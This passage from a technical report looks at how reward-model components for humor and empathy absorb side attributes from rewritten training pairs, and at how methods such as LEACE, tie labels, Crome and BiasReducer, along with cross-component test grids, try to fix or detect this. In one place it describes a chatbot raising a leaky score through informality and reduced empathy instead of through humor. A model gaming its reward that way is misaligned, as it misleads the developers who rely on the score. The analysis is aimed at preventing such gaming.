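LEACE removes too much, because confounders are by definition more common on one side and so also help predict the attribute. In the invented example, funny replies average 0.8 on informality and plain ones 0.1. Once LEACE has made these averages equal, the embedding no longer reflects that the funny replies were more casual, so a linear adjustment has nothing to correct. In Neubrander and colleagues' topic-model simulation, all three kinds of adjustment had an average error of 0.110 after LEACE,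 the same as no adjustment, even though overlap looked almost perfect.

LEACE can also remove too little. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a study of image embeddings, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attribute was still detectable among images with the same label for another property. They call this conditional leakage, which is different from leakage in a rewrite pair. They measured it as the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with the attribute above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. For 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, the average after LEACE was between 0.86 and 0.90, depending on the embedding model. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the original advantage over guessing.

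Most of what survived LEACE was nonlinear. For CLIP, one of the four image models, a linear classifier reached only 0.58 after LEACE, but an attacker who could also use a small neural network reached 0.90. But the methods that adjust for text often use neural networks. If text embeddings behave like these image embeddings, LEACE could remove the confounders from a linear adjustment while a neural network could still detect the attribute, and overlap would still fail.

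Part of the problem is unavoidable for any method that equalizes the overall averages. Suppose 80% of funny replies are casual, compared with 20% of plain ones. A score of 1 for casual replies and 0 for formal ones averages 0.8 for funny replies and 0.2 for plain ones, so the method has to change it. Subtracting 0.6 from every funny reply's score makes the averages equal. But casual replies now score 0.4 if they are funny and 1 if they are plain, so the score differs between funny and plain casual replies, which it didn't before. He et al. prove more generally that if two properties are associated and the embedding keeps a linear signal of the first, its averages can't be equal across values of the second both overall and within each value of the first.

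Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalizes the averages only among examples with the same value of the property to be kept. They tried it on chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube. A linear classifier's score for detecting the collapsed lung fell from 0.91 to 0.73 after LEACE, but only to 0.87 after TC-LEACE. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the score for detecting the tube was about 0.77 after either method.

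For a humor study, this would mean erasing humor separately among casual and formal replies, which would keep the information that funny replies are more often casual. That is much closer to what adjustment needs. But every reply would need an informality label, and a developer who has those labels can adjust for informality directly.

### Steering and residualizing

Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, combine a new way of generating texts with a correction for what else changed. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a language model's internal activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of the features correspond to recognizable concepts, such as insults or Marxism. To steer the model, they add the direction $d$ of one feature to the activations $a$ as it writes:

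$$a' = a + \alpha \, \|a\| \, d$$

The strength $\alpha$ determines how much of the concept to add. One printed example shows that a correction is necessary because the reply's position changes before its tone does. The model plays a council member answering a speaker who wants to ban leaf blowers, and the concept is insults. At strength 0, the reply supports the ban. At 0.2, it is still polite but argues against the ban, and at 0.5 it ridicules the speaker.

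To correct for such changes, Feldman and colleagues compute an embedding of each text and residualize it. For each number in the embedding, they predict its value from whether the text has a high or low level of the feature, and subtract the prediction. What remains serves as the set of controls. (A simpler version drops the direction along which the embeddings vary most.)

They make three assumptions about the controls. The controls must leave overlap. Among texts with the same controls, the other features must be distributed similarly on the two sides, with a distance between the distributions of at most $\delta$. And the expected outcome must not be too sensitive to those features, changing by at most $L$ for each unit of distance. Under these assumptions, the error in the estimated effect is at most

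$$|\tau - \tilde{\tau}| \le 2L\delta$$

Their proof establishes a tighter bound, $L\delta$. The invented rewriter's two sides differ in informality by 0.7, and the reward model subtracts 0.30 for each unit, so the error is at most 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.21. The double-rewrite estimate of 0.29 differed from the true 0.50 by exactly that amount. Nobody can observe $\delta$ in real texts, so the bound shows how the estimate could go wrong but not by how much.

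Residualizing does little to make $\delta$ small. The feature has only two levels, so the best prediction for each number in the embedding is its average among replies at the same level. Subtracting that average gives the two groups equal averages, as LEACE does. In the example, subtracting 0.8 from every funny reply's informality and 0.1 from every plain one's leaves zero for all of them. Controlling for a column of zeros leaves the estimate at 0.29.

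Feldman and colleagues report much lower error with residualized embeddings than with raw ones. They generated 607,500 texts with three language models and simulated outcomes with a true average effect of 5. Raw embeddings predicted the steered feature almost perfectly, so it makes sense that they were poor controls. But the simulated outcomes were functions of the residualized embeddings, so any average difference between the two groups of texts that residualizing removed had no effect on the outcome. In a real study, that difference could be the main source of bias. The results show that residualizing restores overlap, but not that it preserves the confounders.

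### How much an omitted attribute could matter

Since every representation leaves something out, Lin and colleagues calculate how much the omission could change the answer. Their bound has two measurable parts. The first, $\sigma$, is the typical error in predicting the outcome from the attribute and the chosen features. The second, $\nu$, is the typical size of the weights, which grows as overlap gets worse. The bias from omitted features is at most

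$$\sigma \, \nu \, C_Y \, C_D$$

where $C_Y$ and $C_D$ describe how much the omitted features would add to predicting the outcome and to the weights. The researcher has to choose these two values. Dividing the size of the estimate by $\sigma\nu$ gives the robustness value, which is how large $C_Y C_D$ would have to be before the true effect could have the opposite sign.

Suppose the estimated effect of humor on a reward model's score is 0.30. With a short list of features, the typical prediction error is 0.4 and every reply is equally likely to be funny or plain, so $\nu$ is 2. The robustness value is 0.30 / (0.4 × 2), or about 0.38. A full embedding halves the prediction error but gives every reply a propensity of 0.02 or 0.98, which raises $\nu$ to about 7.1. The robustness value falls to 0.21, so the estimate is less secure even though the embedding contains more information.

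Lin and colleagues tried several representations of Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, using a clinical trial as the source of the true difference. The two with the highest robustness values were a set of scores for everyday word categories, calculated with the help of a language model, and a list of seven attributes that GPT-3.5 had extracted from each post. Reducing two of the larger embeddings to 200 dimensions also improved their robustness. But every confidence interval included zero. A high robustness value means an estimate is less sensitive to omitted features, but it doesn't make up for having too few posts.

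Lin and colleagues judge whether a robustness value is high enough by leaving out a feature they know to be important and measuring the loss of explanatory power. A developer could do the same with informality or apologies. If leaving out apologies would nearly reverse the estimated effect of humor, an unlisted attribute of similar importance could do so too.

### What suits humor and empathy

A list of off-target attributes, rated in each reply by a judge model, seems the best starting point for measuring how a reward model responds to humor or empathy. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that such a list can compete with a full embedding, and it lets the developer decide what to hold fixed. The deconfounder doesn't allow that choice because it contains whatever helps predict the outcome. A developer who counts acknowledging a feeling as part of empathy can't exclude it. Length is also awkward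 to control for. Empathy usually takes extra words, so length depends partly on empathy, which violates the separability assumption.

Imai and Nakamura's method is still worth running as a second analysis, since it needs no word list and may pick up attributes that nobody listed. It needs an outcome for every text, but a reward model can supply thousands with little compute. Their proposed check on separability is less helpful here because it requires clean rewrites, which the developer doesn't have. In that check, a person or a language model changes only the attribute, and the developer sees whether the estimated effect stays the same.

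Each of these methods estimates an effect, or how the effect varies between texts, but leaves the pairs confounded. The methods also need an outcome that is separate from the attribute, such as an overall quality score. In the training data for a humor component, the label records which reply is funnier, so the attribute and the outcome are the same and there is no effect to adjust.

Imai and Nakamura's later paper comes closest to reward-model training. They reanalyzed 13,268 comparisons between political arguments with a model much like Bradley-Terry, in which each argument's score is

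$$\beta_T + h(R)$$

Here $\beta_T$ is the persuasiveness of the argument's rhetorical type, and $h(R)$ is a neural network's estimate of what everything else in the text contributes. Appeals to authority were the most persuasive, and personal attacks did badly. A developer could fit the same model to ratings of overall quality to estimate how many points humor adds. But the researchers already knew the type of every argument, whereas a humor component has to detect humor in unlabeled replies, which a single coefficient can't do.

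Weighting is the only one of these methods that carries over directly to training. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs in which exactly one side apologizes. The funny side lacks the apology in 900 of them, and the plain side lacks it in 100. Counting each of the 100 nine times in the training loss balances the two kinds, so a missing apology no longer predicts the label. Weighting reduces precision, because the weighted set is worth only about 360 equally weighted pairs. If the rewriter drops the apology from the funny side every time, no weights can balance the data, and the developer has to write pairs in which the plain side lacks it.

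## What a reward component learns from imperfect pairs

If a rewriter makes every funny reply more casual, weighting the pairs can't separate humor from casual wording, so a reward component trained on them will reward both.

### How leakage enters the score

Suppose the score is a weighted sum of humor, informality and empathy, and all three weights start at zero. In every training pair, the funny reply has 1.0 more humor than the plain one, 0.7 more informality and 0.4 less empathy. Write these differences as $d = (1.0,\ 0.7,\ -0.4)$ and the weights as $w$. The Bradley-Terry loss for a pair is $-\log \sigma(w \cdot d)$, and one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the weights to

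$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \, \sigma(-w \cdot d) \, d$$

The factor $\sigma(-w \cdot d)$ is the probability that the component still assigns to the wrong reply. It is always positive, so every step adds a positive multiple of $d$ to the weights. The weights therefore always equal $c\,d$ for some number $c$ that grows with training.

The funny reply's lead is $w \cdot d = c\,(1.0^2 + 0.7^2 + 0.4^2) = 1.65c$. When the lead reaches three points, which corresponds to a 95% preference, $c$ is 1.82. The component then adds 1.82 points per unit of humor and 1.27 per unit of informality, and subtracts 0.73 per unit of empathy. More training increases all three amounts in the same proportion.

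A chatbot optimized for this score can raise it without jokes. Making a reply one unit more informal and one unit less empathetic adds 2.00 points, which is more than one unit of humor adds.

If the side effects vary from pair to pair, the first training step follows the average difference between the funny and plain replies. Later steps depend more on the pairs that the component still ranks with little confidence, including those whose funny reply stayed fairly formal. But a pair still increases the weight on informality if its funny reply is even slightly more informal than its plain one, and reduces that weight only if the funny reply is less informal.

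The same algebra applies to the last layer of a real reward model if the rest of the network stays fixed. If the whole network is trained, these proportions aren't guaranteed. They could be worse, because exclamation marks are easier to detect than jokes and the network may learn them first.

### What cancels and what doesn't

Suppose the plain originals also contain typos, and the rewriter corrects them. If the developer pairs each funny rewrite with an untouched original, $d$ gets a fourth entry, for typos. If that entry is −1.0, the component would penalize typos as strongly as it rewards humor.

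If both sides go through the rewriter, the correction $a$ appears on both and disappears from the difference:

$$(x_{\text{funny}} + a) - (x_{\text{plain}} + a) = x_{\text{funny}} - x_{\text{plain}}$$

With a matched control or a double rewrite, the typo weight never changes. Informality still differs between the two sides of a pair, because the rewriter adds it only to the funny side.

A weight that training doesn't change keeps its starting value, so a humor component trained from a reward model that penalizes typos will still penalize them. Removing that penalty requires training pairs that differ in typos, with labels that mark the difference as irrelevant.

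### Pairs labeled as ties

Such a label is a tie. Srivastava and colleagues use the following loss for ties, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

The loss has slope $\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, so the slope is zero only when the scores are equal. If a pair differs by one unit of informality and in nothing else, $\Delta$ is the informality weight, and each training step moves that weight toward zero.

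The table shows the weights in the example when the funny reply's lead reaches three points. The second row adds one informality tie and one empathy tie for every humor pair.

| Training data | Humor | Informality | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humor pairs only | 1.82 | 1.27 | −0.73 |
| Humor pairs and clean ties | 2.85 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

This is a large improvement, but it requires ties that differ in only one attribute, and a language model has to write those too. Suppose that asking for casual wording also adds 0.3 units of humor for each unit of informality. The two scores are then equal when the informality weight is −0.3 times the humor weight. With enough training, the component will penalize informality, because the humor that leaked into the ties overcorrects for the informality that leaked into the humor pairs.

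### Changing the question instead of the reply

Crome, Srivastava and colleagues' method, makes ties without rewriting anything. It takes two answers to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them as a tie. In their example, two summaries of the themes of an English Renaissance comedy become answers to a programmer's question about RS232 and RS485, two standards for connecting devices. Neither summary helps answer the new question, so the reward model has no good reason to prefer one.

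In the linear picture, the new question reduces the difference in quality to zero and leaves the differences in length and style in place, as a clean tie requires.

The rest of Crome's data consists of rewrites. Gemini 2.0 Flash named five qualities and, for one quality at a time, improved the rejected answers and degraded the chosen ones in about 60,000 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset. These rewrites also change qualities other than the intended one. In the paper's example about global warming, the version with improved accuracy is also more informative, because it explains how greenhouse gases trap heat. Crome makes ties from both the original comparisons and the rewrite pairs, so the ties also counteract style changes introduced by the rewriting.

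Srivastava and colleagues then train a baseline reward model on the original data and discard the new pairs it already handles well, which are most of them. They keep a preference pair only if the baseline gives the labeled winner less than an 80% chance of winning, and a tie only if the baseline gives one side more than a 70% chance. The final dataset is about 3.5 times the size of the original.

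This filter concentrates training on pairs that the baseline misjudges because of its biases. It would be riskier for humor. If a joke isn't funny, the baseline may be correct not to prefer it, and the filter would keep the mislabeled pair as informative. Crome has a separate verification step, where a humor dataset would need blind ratings.

### What the ties contributed

Srivastava and colleagues compared several kinds of tie. One kind used paraphrases of the same answer, and another used the rejected answer, rewritten to match the chosen one's quality while keeping its own style. Training with any of the kinds of tie worked better than training on the quality rewrites alone. Ties made by swapping the question worked best on RewardBench. Ties made by matching quality worked best on reWordBench, which tests whether a reward model's choices stay the same after harmless changes such as paraphrasing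 or extra punctuation.

They give reasons to distrust the rewritten ties. A paraphrase may accidentally change an answer's quality. Matching two answers in quality is never exact, and it misses the style changes that come with a change in quality.

The main results compare Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds answers from other questions. All three reward models below use Gemma 2 9B and compare two answers directly. The figures are their accuracy on new pairs from the training dataset and on the two benchmarks.

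| Method | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

Crome does slightly worse than the others on new pairs from the training dataset. A developer who looked only at those results would not see that ordinary training had produced a much more fragile model.

Crome's gain over RRM is smaller for reward models that score each answer separately, as a humor component would. With these models, Crome reached 85.5% on RewardBench and RRM reached 83.5%. On the benchmark's hard chat questions, Crome scored 65.8%, below RRM's 69.2%.

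Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, training on rewrites recovers the true value of each quality even when there are many irrelevant attributes, because the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of those attributes. However, the proof assumes that the rewrites are perfect and that changing a quality never changes an irrelevant attribute. Leakage breaks both assumptions, so the support for Crome comes from its experiments.

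Question swapping probably won't work for humor. An answer stops being accurate when the question changes, but "the plane is taking a personal day" is still a joke in reply to a question about chemistry. Labeling the pair a tie would train the component not to reward jokes. In the linear example, equal numbers of humor pairs and swapped ties would keep the preference for the funny reply at 75% and leave the proportions of the three weights unchanged. A better source of ties would be human-written replies that raters find equally funny but that differ in informality.

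### Separating length from content

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, built pairs to separate length from content, which usually go together. They started from 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred reply was longer and used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the replies, which gave about 945,000 new pairs. Some rewrites changed the length but kept the content, for example by adding filler or cutting repetition. Others changed the content but kept the length, for example by removing details.

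Kim and colleagues first used the length rewrites as a test. They scored the original pairs with a reward model, then checked whether the ranking reversed when only the length changed. In 47.4% of the pairs, more than half of the length changes reversed the ranking. The winner was the longer reply in every original pair, so this figure does not estimate the rate for preference data in general. Some reversals may also have been justified, since shortening a reply can remove something useful.

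For each pair that failed the test, Kim and colleagues cut the longer reply to the length of the other reply and labeled the other reply as better. They also paired replies with worse versions of the same length. In the linear model, the equal-length pairs don't change the length weight, while the pairs with a shortened reply remove the advantage that length gave the original winner.

On comparisons in which people had preferred a clearly shorter reply, the original reward model agreed with people 24.9% of the time, and the fine-tuned model agreed 49.3% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, so the model had lost its strong preference for length, but this result doesn't show that it had learned to judge content. Its average score on RewardBench was also close to guessing, at 48.6% before fine-tuning and 50.6% after.

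Training chatbots with the reward models gave better evidence. A judge compared their replies with those of Llama 2 7B, adjusting for length. The chatbot trained with the original reward model won 19.0% of the time. The one trained with the corrected model won 37.2%, with replies just over half as long. Brevity alone doesn't explain the improvement, because a chatbot trained with ODIN, a reward model that scores length and quality separately, wrote replies about as short and won only 12.2%.

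Good data doesn't guarantee that a reward model will learn from it. When Kim and colleagues used the same pairs but trained only a small set of added weights, a common way to save memory, the reward model scored 24.8% on the length test, the same as before.

### Labeling the unwanted feature as worse

Bharadwaj and colleagues labeled replies with an unwanted feature as worse, where Crome would have used a tie. If $c$ is the original chosen reply, $q$ the rejected one and $q'$ its rewrite with more jargon, the difference between the two sides of a training pair has two parts:

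$$c - q' = (c - q) + (q - q')$$

The difference $d$ between the two texts in a pair has two parts, the original difference in quality and the change made by the rewrite. The reward model can rank the pair correctly from the difference in quality alone. When it is already confident in the ranking, $\sigma(-w \cdot d)$ is small and the model learns little about jargon. This design is reasonable for correcting a model that scores overall quality, but a component that should score only jargon would learn quality too.

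Bharadwaj and colleagues used only 500 to 1,000 rewrites per feature. The table shows the change after training against each feature, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | Preference for the feature | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
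| List formatting | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. Before this training, the reward models already favored lists about as much as people did, and sycophancy somewhat less, so training against those features had nothing useful to correct. A "worse" label keeps pushing a weight down however low it already is, whereas a tie label stops pushing when the weight reaches zero. Neither label can train a model to favor lists as much as people do, which requires human judgments.

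The rewrites also changed more than the intended attribute. In a printed example about research on clarifying questions, the specific reply is continuous prose and the vague one is a list of points with headings. The same instruction produced the training rewrites for vagueness, so the reward model may have learned from them to penalize lists. Such a side effect can't be seen in the table, because each row comes from models trained against that row's feature.

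The team also pooled the rewrites for length, jargon and vagueness to train models against all three together. The preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the 20.9% for people. The preference for length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above the 33.7% for people. RewardBench accuracy fell by only about 0.9% on average.

### Repeating the correction

A developer could use a flawed first model to make better training data for a second. Plyler and Chi (2025) tried this in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* with classifiers that choose one sentence of a review and predict a rating from it. In their example, reviews are labeled by whether the beer smells good, but beers that smell good usually taste good too, so the classifier sometimes chooses the sentence about taste.

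Their method rewrites the chosen sentence to reverse its meaning, gives the new review the opposite label, and adds it to the data. A new classifier trains on the enlarged dataset, and its choices guide the next round of rewriting.

Suppose the classifier chooses the wrong sentence with probability $\alpha$. In Plyler and Chi's simplified analysis, where half of all beers smell good, one round of rewriting changes how well each sentence predicts the label:

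$$P_{\text{smell}} \rightarrow \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{smell}} \qquad P_{\text{taste}} \rightarrow \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha) + \alpha\,P_{\text{taste}}$$

In one of their simulations, the smell sentence initially predicts the label 90% of the time and the taste sentence 85%, and $\alpha$ starts at 27%. After one round, smell predicts the label 79% of the time and taste only 59%. The gap has grown from 5 points to 20, so the next classifier makes fewer mistakes.

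The process can also go wrong and converge on taste if the first classifier is bad enough, because each round then removes more of the useful information. In this example, taste becomes the better predictor if the classifier chooses the wrong sentence more than about 53% of the time.

Plyler and Chi report better results than the baselines on all eight of their datasets, including two written by a language model. Reviews with one sentence per topic suit the method because it can replace one sentence and leave the others alone. But humor and informality often share the same words. A developer could still try repeated rounds, but should first check that the initial component responds more to jokes than to casual wording.

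### The right direction and the wrong attribute

BiasReducer, Liu and colleagues' method for editing an already trained reward model, gives the most direct evidence of what a model learns from rewrites alone. It trains an encoder on the reward model's internal representations, with one dimension for each of seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy.

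Ordinary preference pairs and rewrites give these dimensions their meaning. For each preference pair, a simple program measures how much the two replies differ in an attribute, for example by counting words. The rewrites show which way a dimension should move when its attribute increases.

Liu and colleagues took several precautions against artifacts. For verbosity and emoji, they subtracted the change in a matched-control rewrite from the change in the requested rewrite. For formatting and confidence, they used rewrites in both directions. They assigned changes shared by the different rewrites to an extra artifact dimension, which they never used to edit the reward model.

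They then removed each kind of supervision in turn. The table gives averages over five reward models. The first column is the correlation between each dimension and its attribute in ordinary replies, and the second is how often the dimension changed in the right direction on rewrites. The third is the dimension's association with the other named attributes, where lower is better.

| Supervision | Correlation in ordinary replies | Right direction on rewrites | Association with other attributes |
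|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 99% | 0.08 |
| No ordinary pairs | 0.17 | 100% | 0.31 |
| No rewrites | 0.53 | 75% | 0.08 |
| No artifact dimension | 0.55 | 100% | 0.09 |

Trained without the ordinary pairs, the encoder got the direction right on essentially every rewrite but hardly tracked the attributes in ordinary text. Even an encoder trained without any attribute labels tracked them better, with an average correlation of 0.26 when Liu and colleagues picked its best-matching dimension for each attribute afterwards.

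PrefPalette's small models could have the same weakness, despite ranking held-out rewrites almost perfectly.

The comparison favors the ordinary pairs in some ways. They provided the same measurements that the correlation uses. When Liu and colleagues removed this supervision, they also removed the penalty for association with other attributes, which helps to explain the rise from 0.08 to 0.31. Hedging had no rewrites, so without the ordinary pairs it had no supervision. But this lack of supervision for hedging doesn't explain the low correlation, because even if hedging contributed zero, the other six attributes would average only 0.20.

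The artifact dimension made little difference to these measures. Removing it from the version of BiasReducer that combines several edits lowered scores on the three benchmarks by between 0.7 and 2.7 points, averaged over the five reward models. But one model improved on all three without it, so the dimension's value is uncertain.

### Better accuracy without isolation

In Liu and colleagues' tests, editing the final layer raised accuracy more than fine-tuning on rewrite pairs did, on RM-Bench-Hard and on two other benchmarks. The table gives the average gains in percentage points:

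| Benchmark | Fine-tuning on rewrite pairs | Editing the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 2.0 | 8.3 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 4.2 | 18.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 3.5 | 6.9 |

The editing method had an advantage because it had access to the benchmark's replies, though not the correct answers, before selecting which attributes to correct. It also relied less on rewrites, using them to help define each dimension but taking the direction of each edit from how that dimension varied across ordinary replies.

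The largest gain was on Arena-StyleConflict, where BiasReducer raised average accuracy over the five reward models from 32.8% to 50.8%, about what guessing would score. This gain is also the hardest to interpret. The benchmark contains only comparisons in which people preferred the shorter reply, so any shift toward brevity raises the score, even an excessive one. An edit of strength 1 removes the linear relationship between the reward and an attribute, and a stronger edit reverses it. For one reward model, BiasReducer chose a strength of 1.5 for length on this benchmark, enough to start favoring short replies.

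Accuracy can rise when the encoder gets worse at identifying the attributes. For the smallest reward model, removing the ordinary pairs reduced the correlation from 0.52 to 0.18 but increased the gain on RM-Bench-Hard from 7.0 points to 10.2 and the gain on JudgeBiasBench from 1.7 to 4.3. Editing the "confidence" dimension can improve a reward model even if that dimension doesn't represent confidence.

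That may be enough for someone who wants a better general reward model. Liu and colleagues trained two chatbots with an edited reward model and with the original. A judge found unnecessary verbosity in 58% of Qwen3 4B's replies after training with the edited model, compared with 74% after training with the original. The judge also rated the replies slightly higher for quality after training with the edited model. A humor component has to meet a stricter standard, because its score is supposed to measure humor.

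BiasReducer's results suggest training the humor component on natural pairs as well as rewrites. Liu and colleagues had 53,678 natural pairs, and a program could measure the attributes in all of them. A program can't count humor the way it counts words, so people would have to rate the natural pairs. Nobody has yet established how many ratings they would need.

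## Testing the finished component

A component trained on pairs that differ only in a joke can still score something other than humor. If it is built from an existing reward model, it may inherit that model's scoring of attributes the pairs hold fixed, such as length. Suppose the existing model gave one point for every 50 extra words, and training adds three points for a joke. The component ranks every training pair correctly because both replies in a pair are the same length. But it scores a plain reply of 250 words one point higher than a funny reply of 50 words.

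The pairs also contrast a joke with no joke, never a good joke with a bad one, so a component can rank every pair correctly by detecting an attempt at humor. If most of the rewriter's jokes treat objects as people, like the plane taking a personal day, the component can rank most pairs correctly by detecting personification. Checking the pairs before training can't show which of these the component will learn, so the developer has to test the trained component.

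### Agreement with people on natural replies

In the basic test, people compare natural replies to the same prompt and say which is funnier, and the developer counts how often the component agrees. The question has to be about humor because asking which reply is better tests something else, as an audit of ArmoRM shows.

ArmoRM, one of the reward models that Reber and colleagues studied, has 19 labeled "heads", each of which turns the same internal state into a separate score. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained the heads on ratings from eight datasets, not on rewrite pairs. They tested only the combined reward. One researcher later tested the heads separately and reported the results in a forum post. A head passed if, in at least 65% of pairs, it gave the higher score to the reply people had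 chosen, and the result was statistically significant.

| Test data | Pairs | Heads that passed |
|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf, ordinary preference data | 800 | 1 of 19 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 17 of 19 |
| HelpSteer2, overall ratings | 799 | 18 of 19 |

In the first result, at least four heads predicted human judgment above chance, so the researcher's summary that only one did is too harsh. With 800 pairs, any score over about 53.5% is above chance, and at least three heads besides the one the researcher counts scored between 57% and 61%.

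The researcher concludes that the heads work, but that this is hard to see in ordinary preference data because every quality varies at once. However, the high counts are weak evidence that the heads measure the qualities they are named for. Five of the 19 heads rate computer code, so at least four of them must have agreed with people's overall ratings on HelpSteer2. Heads with such different labels probably agree with overall ratings because they all respond to general quality, so a humor component that did equally well on this test would be suspect.

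A better test in the same post uses HelpSteer2's separate human ratings of five qualities. The researcher selected pairs in which one quality differed by at least two points on a five-point scale and the others by at most one. The matching head picked the right reply in 95% of the pairs for verbosity and 86% for complexity, but only 67% for helpfulness. A head labeled "engagement" picked the right reply in 72% of the helpfulness pairs, but its lead over the helpfulness head was ten pairs out of 200, which could be chance.

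The figures for individual heads are uncertain because the post gives results for "engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness", and none of the 19 heads in the original paper has those names. ArmoRM also trained on ratings of the same five qualities in an earlier dataset, HelpSteer, so HelpSteer2 is not an entirely new test for it. The method is still worth copying. A developer could collect separate ratings of humor, informality and warmth for natural replies, then test the component on pairs that differ mainly in humor.

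In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model with separate heads for accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context. To remove general quality, they subtracted from each head's scores whatever the average of the other four heads could predict. They did the same with the reference ratings, then correlated what remained of the scores and ratings. Every head correlated most strongly with the reference rating for its own attribute, at between 0.59 and 0.79. This is good evidence that the heads differ, but it doesn't show that people would agree, because the reference ratings came from the same two language models that supplied the training ratings.

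The test replies also have to resemble those that the component will score. In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, Larson (2026) trained a humor scorer on human ratings of *New Yorker* cartoon captions. It could rank captions from new contests, but its rankings of replies in workplace conversations tended to be the reverse of those from another automatic humor measure. That measure had serious faults too, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which was wrong. Larson didn't use the caption scorer for training.

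### Separating empathy from length

Shi and colleagues ran a comparable test for empathy. People rated replies from 1 to 5, and no participant saw two versions of the same reply. They then checked whether automatic scorers ranked the replies in the same order as people's median ratings. One set of comparisons paired an empathetic reply with a short neutral one, and the other paired it with an unempathetic reply of similar length and content.

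| Scorer | Agreement, short neutral reply | Agreement, matched reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 98.7% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 99.7% | 59.7% |
| Model trained on human ratings | 97.0% | 58.3% |
| Model trained on human ratings and generated contrasts | 97.7% | 58.3% |
| SocioT Warmth, an older score | 11.7% | 50.7% |

A developer who ran only the comparison with short replies would think that four of these scorers had nearly solved the problem. The matched comparison is harder to interpret because Shi and colleagues counted near-ties as disagreements. If people often saw little difference between the matched replies, even a perfect scorer would fall well short of 100% agreement.

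SocioT Warmth seems to reward brevity. It gave "OK." a score of 0.153, but gave 0.091 to a reply that said the situation sounded tough, apologized and offered to listen. When replies were matched for length, it no longer strongly favored the wrong one, but it was still poor at distinguishing the right one.

The two trained models provide unusually direct evidence about synthetic contrasts. Both learned from human empathy ratings of about 45,000 texts. One was also trained to score a language model's more empathetic rewrite above the original text and a less empathetic rewrite below it. On held-out texts, scores from the model trained without these contrasts had a correlation of 0.82 with human ratings, compared with 0.69 for the model trained with them.

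The objective may explain the drop. It places every original between its two generated versions, even when people gave the original the highest possible rating, so the experiment doesn't show that all rewrite pairs would cause the same drop. But the contrasts also didn't improve the model's agreement with people on matched replies, where they should have helped most.

### The cross-component grid

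A developer with several components can also score each one on the pairs made for every other attribute. The results form a grid, with a row for each edited attribute and a column for each component. Each cell contains the average change in the component's score, divided by the spread of its scores on natural replies so that the columns are comparable. The values on the diagonal should be large and the others close to zero.

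The invented component learned to add 1.82 points for a unit of humor and 1.27 for a unit of informality. It ranks its own humor pairs almost perfectly. But the grid clearly shows that on pairs that differ only in informality, its score rises 70% as much as it would for the same amount of humor.

Wang, Wu and colleagues built such a grid for their five heads. A language model edited 200 good replies to make each worse in one respect at a time, and human reviewers corrected the edits. For each edited quality, the matching head's average score fell the most. On scales from 1 to 5, these scores fell by 0.929 for clarity, 0.633 for compliance, 0.174 for fidelity, 0.153 for accuracy and 0.140 for coverage.

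The paper concludes that the heads distinguish the five qualities. The rows of the table support this, but the compliance column doesn't. Making a reply less clear lowered its compliance score by 0.858, while making it less compliant lowered that score by only 0.633. A reader therefore can't tell from a low compliance score whether the reply ignored an instruction or was just unclear.

The edits for clarity may have been larger, and an unclear reply may actually break a format instruction. Rewrite pairs have the same ambiguity. If the casual side of an informality pair is also a little funnier, a perfect humor component should score it higher, so the developer also needs people to rate the humor of those pairs. If people find the two sides equally funny but the component scores the casual one higher, the component is at fault.

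The developer can write the test pairs with a different language model from the one that wrote the training rewrites, so that the component can't succeed by recognizing patterns in that model's writing. The developer can also add a row to the grid that compares original replies with versions that a model has only rephrased. Any consistent change in that row shows that the component responds to rewriting itself.

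### Adding a cue without the quality

A component may also respond to the usual signs of an attribute. To test this, the developer adds a sign of humor to a reply and leaves out the humor:

> I'm sorry your flight was cancelled; the plane will not be flying today. Haha! You can rebook free until 6 p.m. at the desk or in the app.

The addition makes the reply stranger and probably ruder, but not funnier. A humor component shouldn't reward it.

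Larson ran this test on an automatic reward for humor in conversation. A language model played the other person, and the reward depended on the probability that the model's next message would begin with laughter. Larson didn't train this reward on rewrite pairs, so a component trained on them may have different faults. But the tests work on any scorer, and a component trained on jokes that come with laughter or emoji could easily have the same weakness.

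Larson added short phrases to replies in 500 conversations and measured the change in the log probability of laughter. As a countermeasure, Larson deleted laughter from the text before scoring it.

| Added text | Change before the countermeasure | Change after it |
|---|---|---|
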